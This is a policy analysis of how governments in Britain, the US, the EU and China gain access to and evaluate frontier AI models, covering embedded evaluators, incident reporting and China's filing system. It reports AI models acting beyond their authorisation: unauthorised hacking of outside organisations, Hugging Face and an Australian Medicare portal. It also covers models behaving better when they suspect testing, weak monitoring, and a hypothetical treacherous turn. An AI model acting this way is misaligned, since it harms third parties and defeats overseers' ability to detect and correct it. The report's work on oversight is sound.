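Even American agencies can't count on access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to more than 40 companies and organisations, but not to CISA, which helps to protect American banks and power plants from hackers. About two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Axios reported that CISA still lacked it, while the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Anthropic may not have refused CISA access. It had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff, may have been slow to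 ask. But CISA had no right to the model, and White House and Treasury officials were still negotiating with Anthropic over access for civilian agencies.

Testers also need the developer to turn off safeguards. Removing the refusals trained into a model usually requires a separate version of it. If the developer supplies only the public version, testers have to break the safeguards first.

Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful with such versions. In AISI's summer cyber tests, Mythos 5, running without its cyber safeguards, took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers can also be hacked. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.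 A government can address these concerns by paying for secure facilities and live monitoring.

### Training, internal use and incidents

Evaluators who see only the finished model miss much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to place its own staff inside developers. But AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also support it, since the model usually suspected that it was being tested.

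AI developers hold the training records and monitoring logs, and they employ the staff who could explain them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, and four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can read a company's conclusions in a summary, but they can't check them without the underlying records.

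SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Britain has no equivalent, so AISI learns of an incident inside a company only if the company or a victim discloses it.

A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material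 for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Seven months therefore passed before the fourth incident was discovered, partly through an outsider's request for records. A duty to keep and search logs might have helped during those months, but a duty to report incidents would have achieved nothing because the incident was still undiscovered.

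### Computing power and model credits

A government that rents or owns servers can run any open-weight model. For a closed model, it needs the developer's servers and either pays for tokens or gets them free. Free use is common. For example, Anthropic gave METR free tokens for METR's work at the company in autumn 2026.

Britain's AISI could easily pay for the tokens it uses in routine tests instead of relying on free ones. At the illustrative prices used earlier, testing 15 models a year costs $6 million, about 7.5% of AISI's £60 million baseline budget but 60% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. CAISI would need more money to do the same, and neither could regularly afford $8 million tests of the longest tasks.

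Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on developers much more heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in computing power, model credits and technical support, which could make up two-thirds of the lab's resources. The companies could also decide which models the credits cover, and the lab may need them to lift the blocks on high-risk biology in models such as Fable 5.

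Because the lab won't be judging the companies that support it, the risk is more that it builds its systems around models it can't replace if the credits run out. The government could replace the companies' contribution for at most £200 million, which is more than three times AISI's baseline annual budget. A cheaper precaution would be to ensure the lab's systems also work with an open-weight model, even one some months behind the best closed models.

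### What METR learned from material the public did not see

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

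METR's reviewers came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after they read examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. An official who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal report, so it didn't test the monitoring directly. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

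METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risks of automating research, show what a closer reading can add. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the February edition did not support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. To reach that view, METR used the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data.

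### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, but both have less access and narrower rights to publish.

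Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

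The first large assessment from inside Anthropic was METR's estimate of how fast the company was progressing. It had a looser rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by saying the material could speed up other developers. The work had begun in August, which may explain why the terms differed from those announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

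OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary and are mostly narrower than those Anthropic gave METR.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | six people for four months, studying whether models secretly undermine their controls | needs approval for substantive talks with staff not on an agreed list |
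| Transluce | six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | can't publish results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and a planned test of its monitors | the first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | analysis of what happens inside models during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

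OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information and delay publication, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organisation will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

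Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

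Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But JPMorgan Chase had 65 examiners in 2012, compared with six people in Anthropic's scheme, and bank examiners work for the state. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that the social ties haven't silenced it, but a company can still decline to renew an agreement with a private evaluator. No government is a party to any of these arrangements.

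### Why a bigger budget may add little

METR's assessment at Anthropic took very little labour. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 person-years, and held about fifteen interviews. At the $454,000 per employee derived earlier from IFP's figures for CAISI, that labour would cost less than $300,000, or 3% of CAISI's annual appropriation. CAISI could afford the same work on its current budget, but Anthropic would have to give CAISI's staff access.

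Extra money does even less when a developer withholds a model. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models in a year and give evaluators early access to 12. A body that can test 12 models covers 60% of releases. If its budget doubles and it can test 24, it still covers 60%, though it can test each of the 12 more thoroughly. AISI had a similar problem in September 2026, when it apparently missed several new models without losing any staff or money.

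Access without expertise also has little value. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Expertise may also help a body get access, as it perhaps helped AISI with Mythos. Security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Mythos, according to The New York Times. So money matters most until a body can make good use of everything developers offer it. AISI is probably near that point for finished models, and CAISI is further from it.

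### The EU's power to demand access

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used the mildest, the request for information, later that month. It is not publicly known to have used its stronger power to demand access to a model.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a provider's model if the provider's answers to a request under Article 91 are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the provider's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A unit of 36 people could therefore use testers from organisations like METR and Apollo instead of waiting years to train its own.

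The AI Act is weaker for models that a company never sells. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes some models used only for internal processes. The AI Office can ask how a provider developed a model it sells in Europe, but a company could plausibly resist questions about a stronger model that only its own staff use. A company could also launch a model elsewhere first, although staying out of the European market for long would be expensive.

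### Licences, contracts and reputation

A licensing law would bar a developer from releasing a model until it had satisfied the regulator, whereas the EU's regulator has to request access and then enforce the request if the developer refuses. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a similar bill, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed it, and the White House's June 2026 order rejects compulsory licensing.

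Licensing makes the number of testers more important. If developers submit 40 models in a year and the government can test only 15, the other 25 have to wait or get only a superficial check. Ministers would be under pressure to approve models without proper testing. A licence required only for release would also miss models that a company never releases, so the law would have to cover internal use too.

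Governments can also bargain as customers. A department wouldn't need a new law to buy only from developers that give the state's evaluators early models and training records. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how such bargaining can fail. Axios reports that the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons from the Pentagon's uses of Claude. It held out even though the government labelled it a supply chain risk. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) describes officials later seeking the company's newest model for federal agencies.

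A developer would find evaluation terms easier to accept than the Pentagon's demands, because evaluation doesn't require it to support uses it opposes. Governments have the most leverage as buyers when several companies sell similar models. They have the least with a model like Mythos, which agencies wanted badly and could not get elsewhere, even though testing matters most in such cases.

Developers have their own reasons to want credible tests. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions based on information it can't publish. A respected outside evaluator helps with that and can reassure customers too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the terms OpenAI agreed to in November were narrower than its September promise, which suggests that public attention affects how much a company offers.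 Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such tests when a finding would help competitors or delay a profitable model.

A government evaluator has one advantage over a nonprofit, because it doesn't have to publish everything it learns. Bank examiners see confidential records and act on them in private. Officials bound by similar confidentiality rules could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted without passing it to rivals. Developers would have to trust the government to keep it secret, and the government would have to pay for security good enough to earn that trust.

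### What money can buy and what needs a law

| What evaluators need | What money can do | What needs a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early models | test open-weight models soon after release | guaranteed delivery of closed models before use |
| Versions without safeguards | pay for secure facilities and for attempts to break safeguards | a duty to supply the version |
| Training and internal use | pay experts to read the records | a right to see the records and question staff |
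| Incident reports | help victims to detect and investigate attacks | duties to keep logs, search them and report |
| Computing power | replace free tokens for models already on sale | a guaranteed supply for unreleased models |

An access law would probably add more to Britain's capacity over the next three years than another large increase in AISI's budget. AISI already has funding coming for more evaluators, but it has no legal right to the models and records they would study. The law would give the government leverage over American developers mainly through their sales in Britain, so it would work better if the EU or the US had similar rules. In the US, Congress could give CAISI access to nearly all the leading Western developers with one statute, but CAISI has at most a few dozen people and could not use that access fully. The EU already has much of the law it needs, and its next step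 is to use Article 92 to evaluate a model, hiring outside experts if its own unit is too small.

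## China's filing system as a case of fast growth in state review

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had cleared 64 generative AI services for public use by the end of 2023, according to Cui (2025). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. By comparison, AISI tested a little over 30 models in its first two years. The CAC grew this quickly by reusing a registry it already ran, making filing compulsory and leaving much of the testing to companies. The system is good evidence that a government can quickly get companies to submit their products, but much weaker evidence that it can quickly learn to test for dangerous abilities, because the CAC's reviewers mainly check what a service writes.

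### From a registry of algorithms to a review of chatbots

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three Chinese lawyers (解, 任 and 周, 2026), traces the system back to rules that took effect in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that picks videos, posts or products for each user. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to file it within ten working days of launching the service, so the registry began as a record of products already in use. That August the CAC published the first 30 entries, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

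Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) followed in January 2023. They used the same registry but extended it to companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its public chatbot and once for its business customers.

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Seven government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, only three months later (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*), and it took effect on 15 August. The final text was more lenient than the draft, which had required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", a standard the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought chatbots might never meet.

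The Interim Measures mostly repeated the older duties to file and to carry out a security assessment, but in practice the CAC added a much tougher procedure in which officials test the service before its launch. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, quotes one of them as saying that practice started first and formal law might follow.

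The tests became more uniform after that. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in February 2024 and a draft national standard in May. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it has little chance of completing a filing.

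### One filing from start to finish

A company needs a full model filing if it offers the Chinese public a generative service using a model that it built, fine-tuned or runs itself. An app that only calls an already filed model over the internet needs a lighter app registration with the local CAC office. A tool used only by a company's own employees generally needs neither, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for foreign companies. Many services must also complete the older algorithm filing, a "dual filing" requirement that *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes as still in force. The testing takes place in the model filing, while the algorithm filing is largely a formality.

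The company first gets a form from the provincial CAC office and then assesses its own service. The national standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes its own banks of test questions, updates them monthly and has to reach these scores:

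| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | refuses at most 5% |

Staff have to check one sample of 1,000 answers by hand, and software checks another. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

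The company then sends the provincial office its assessment, keywords, test questions and rules for labelling training data. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* also requires test accounts both with and without the service's added content filters, which lets officials see the model's unfiltered output. British and American testers get such access only if the developer agrees.

In Guangdong, the provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If it finds problems, the company changes the model or the paperwork and submits again. Once satisfied, the office passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. If the company passes, it receives a filing number that it must display in its product; otherwise, it has to file again. Provinces may differ, since some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said that provincial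 offices ran tests and others said they only forwarded documents.

Officials often expect more than the standard requires. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* cites advice from the Chinese technology company NetEase to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the required 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of the required 95%.

The whole filing process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's city government cut its average from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance.

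Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as registering a security assessment, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The procedure in Guangzhou's guide supports Sheehan, at least for model filings. Outright rejection seems rare, though. A company whose service falls short keeps adjusting it, possibly for a long time, and the CAC publishes only successful filings.

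### How fast the number of reviews has grown

The algorithm registry produced the largest numbers. The CAC published 492 deep synthesis algorithms in June 2024 and 487 in August, according to Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China*. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,234 deep synthesis algorithms by April 2025, plus 505 generative AI records, with 250 to 300 new entries of both kinds a month. Qian's collection, which runs to November 2025, has more than 6,000 entries. Most of these entries went through the easy algorithm filing, so they are weak evidence of how much testing the state can do.

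Model filings are a better measure. The table gives the CAC's totals and the average number of new cases per month since the previous row.

| Date | Model filings | New per month | App registrations | New per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 | – |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 31 | 306 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 69 | 435 | 65 |
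| June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 | 27 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 | 89 |

The totals for 2024 are in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, the November 2025 total is in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), and the June 2026 total is in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The total number of model filings doubled from 611 to 1,245 in the year to the end of October 2026. This overstates the growth in capacity, because a running total rises even if reviewers never work any faster. The number of new filings in each period is a better measure. The CAC completed 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, an increase of 87%. The 2025 figure is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, the CAC completed 497, which was 61% more than in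 the same months of 2025.

At those rates, the yearly number of full reviews doubles every 13 to 17 months, about as fast as AISI's technical staff grew. The pace has been uneven. The CAC completed 137 model filings in the last two months of 2025 and 133 in September and October 2026.

App registrations grew much faster. Chinese authorities completed 1,017 cases, including registrations, in the first ten months of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Much of the recent growth therefore comes from this lighter procedure.

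### What made the growth possible

When the Interim Measures took effect, the CAC had been running its registry for 17 months and already had provincial offices supervising online content. The registry started with recommendation algorithms and became a central part of later AI rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Using the existing registry and offices saved the government from setting up a new body, but it left some offices with far more work than others. The city of Beijing alone accounts for about 30% of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

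Companies joined the filing system because they were compelled to. About two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-type services, telling developers they lacked the permits to operate in China. The state thus got a private company to do some of the enforcement. Local governments also reward filing. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, so some of the growth in the figures probably reflects companies collecting subsidies.

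Some AI products skip filing even though it is mandatory. By July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Sabio lists missing filings among the campaign's targets, along with others such as weak filtering and missing labels, so an unknown share of the 14,000 had not filed.

Standard tests reduced the work needed to review each case. When every applicant submits the same set of documents and faces the same pass marks, an official can compare applicants quickly and doesn't need to design a new test. The standard's drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave them influence over the rules they must follow.

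Companies, provinces and perhaps outside laboratories do much of the work. Developers could hire an outside agency for the self-assessment, but by 2024 almost none had. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced its official tests to organisations they did not name.

Even so, one of the lawyers said the CAC was struggling with the volume in 2024 and was considering limiting the full procedure to a smaller number of high-risk models. The app registration route also reduces the number of full reviews. If 50 companies build apps on one filed model, the state tests the model once and gives the apps a lighter check. In September and October 2026, 63% of all completed cases took that route.

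### How deep the reviews go

None of the standard's 31 risks covers a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, help make a biological weapon or evade human control. Its clauses on national security and terrorism might catch some dangerous answers, but companies test for these with simple questions, and the draft that Bit Wise examined did not require any attempt to trick the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

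The question bank shows the same priorities. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those 17 risks therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 required questions, or about three-quarters.

A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for questions about weapons. A censor can tolerate an occasional embarrassing reply, but one working recipe for a nerve agent is enough to do great harm. If a model gives a harmful answer to one dangerous question in ten, and the answers are independent, a user who asks ten such questions has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one harmful answer.

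The filing figures also miss much of what happens at the frontier. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry because companies rarely file new versions. The standard tells companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, so the state relies on them just when a model's abilities change. The system does not cover military models or models that companies use only internally. Filing a service also does little about weights that anyone can download, such as those of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

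At the other extreme, many filed services are far from the frontier. One belongs to Mercedes-Benz, whose in-car assistant runs on technology from ByteDance's Douyin. The city of Beijing recommended the service and several national authorities then reviewed it, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

Chinese authorities publish little about how many people do this work, so outsiders can't calculate the effort per review. At the current rate of about 600 model filings a year, giving each one the 12 people and six weeks assumed earlier for a light test of a frontier model would take nearly 1,000 testers. If two people spent a week on each filing, 27 would be enough. The true number may lie anywhere in that range or outside it, and the number of filings alone isn't enough to narrow it down.

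### Signs of change since 2025

The filing standard has moved away from frontier risks. The February 2024 technical document included an instruction for developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The draft standard dropped that passage three months later. The final standard also leaves these risks off its list, though it does require companies to check their models regularly for hidden backdoors.

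Chinese guidance outside the filing system now covers frontier risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing such risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That September the cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which also covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These documents suggest that Chinese institutions could write tests for these risks, but companies don't have to follow either document to complete a filing.

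An amended Cybersecurity Law has called for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks since January 2026, and in July the government's main planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

The reviews themselves have expanded most clearly towards consumer protection. In April 2026 five government bodies issued rules for companion chatbots and similar services, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* calls a significant addition to Chinese AI regulation. The rules took effect on 15 July, and the CAC's latest batch includes one such service, along with three services that run on mobile phones. Adding a pass mark for hacking or weapons knowledge to the filing standard would be much better evidence of a turn towards frontier risks than another general framework.

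### What other governments could copy

A compulsory filing number would be the easiest feature of China's system to adopt. A government could require one before a frontier model goes on sale, and app stores and cloud companies could check for it. Only a handful of companies develop such models, so this would take few staff. If companies had to file as soon as their own employees started using a model, governments would also get a list of internal models, which they now lack and which China's system doesn't provide.

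Governments could also have every developer hand over the same documents and a test account without filters. Evaluators would then spend less time negotiating and could start sooner. Testers of frontier models would need more than a Chinese filing contains, including a version of the model without its trained refusals.

The lighter route for apps would suit the EU's AI Office, which may soon have to supervise many products built on general-purpose models. The office could examine each model thoroughly once and require much less of the products that use it.

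Having companies run the tests would reduce state staffing by less than the Chinese figures suggest. By the earlier estimate, testing every frontier model would take 120 to 420 people, of whom only 25 to 180 would run the tests. If developers did all of that work, the state would need between a fifth and two-fifths fewer people, though some of those people would have to stay to check the developers' results. The state would also still need people to design tests, because methods for testing frontier risks are unsettled, whereas China could delegate its reviews because officials already knew what they wanted a chatbot to refuse.

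China's record is most impressive for its speed. The CAC went from draft rules to 64 cleared services in about eight months, which is fast enough even for the one-year window. Britain and the US probably could not match that pace, because they have no registry to extend and would first have to pass a law requiring developers to file.

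## Whether a serious AI incident would trigger rapid growth

Judging by 2026, a serious AI incident gets a government's attention within days of becoming public, but the government gains working evaluators only after more than a year, if at all. Britain promised AISI more money about 100 days after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, and the people hired with that money will probably finish their first evaluation in late 2027. In the US, CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

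Many people who expect governments to catch up are counting on a surge, a crisis-driven rise in capacity much faster than the earlier trend. Their argument has four premises: a warning shot (an AI incident that alarms the public or governments but leaves them able to respond) will come before the worst harm, governments will recognise it, they will respond by building capacity, and the new capacity will be ready in time. If each premise has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all four hold is 24% (0.7^4). At 90% each, it is 66%.

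### Whether a warning would come and governments would notice

The most dangerous systems might give no warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while people can still shut it down and acts on those goals only once they can't. The incidents of 2026 count against the bleakest reading of this idea, because several models misbehaved while the damage they could do was still small. But people can record only the incidents they notice, so the known cases may come mostly from the clumsier models. A warning also helps only if there is enough time to respond before a worse incident, and faster AI research could cut that time to months.

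Officials may also miss or misread a warning. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined "focusing events", which quickly draw attention to a problem, as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore can't settle on a reassuring account before anyone else has heard the news.

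AI incidents often don't come to light quickly. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, but the government didn't find out until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government may have caused some of the delay itself. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

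It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused an incident. After a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department in late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted it. His office said more cautiously that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. Burnham also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, The Straits Times reports. If such attacks become routine, each new one will attract less attention.

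A failure to recognize AI's risks was probably not the main obstacle to expanding state AI capacity in 2026. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

### Whether governments would build capacity in time

An alarmed government may do very little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, argued this in a 2022 essay, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. He pointed out that Covid had killed millions of people and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. The US did restrict federal funding for such research in May 2025, but only five years after the pandemic began and after a change of president.

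A government that does act may do something other than expand its testing body. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy changes when all three come together in a "policy window", which usually closes soon. Officials in a hurry pick from proposals that already exist, and for AI those include bans, voluntary promises and reorganisations. The US, for example, banned foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without adding any evaluators.

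The best historical evidence for the surge argument is the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A year later the agency had more than 50,000 screeners and had replaced private staff at nearly all commercial airports. Hiring this quickly was expensive, and the main recruitment contract rose from about $104 million to more than $700 million. But screeners needed only a few weeks of training, and the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were far worse than what most people mean by a warning shot.

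Other reforms took longer. Congress passed a new oil pollution law 17 months after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened nearly three years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

These delays can be compared with the time available. Let A be the time from an incident to official attention and P the time from attention to a decision, with L again the lead time. If G is the gap between the warning and the worst harm, a surge works only if

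A + P + L ≤ G.

In Australia, A was a little over three months and P about a month and a half. Adding the six-month emergency lead time estimated earlier for CAISI brings the total to 11 months. With a normal American lead time, the total is more than two years, so a one-year gap would be far too short.

### Washington from Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month. Within days, IFP reports, the White House hastily set up a multi-agency task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. On day 28 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with three more developers, which Axios described as a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Trump's order on classified cyber tests came on day 56.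 None of these steps gave CAISI more money or any power over developers.

The alarm over the summer was different because models had now hacked real organisations. On 29 September, about 75 days after the Hugging Face breach, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies will set up "robust internal controls", have an outside auditor assess them and create board committees to read the auditors' reports. The companies also promised to work to stop their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

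The accord adds little to state capacity. Trump called it "morally binding", and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. By early November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance. According to the accord's text, the steps might later become law, in which case regulators would inherit working audit systems. For now, though, officials can cite the accord as a response without hiring anyone.

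Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, on 4 October. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that it is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", while protecting Americans' interests. Trump named no specific actions or powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

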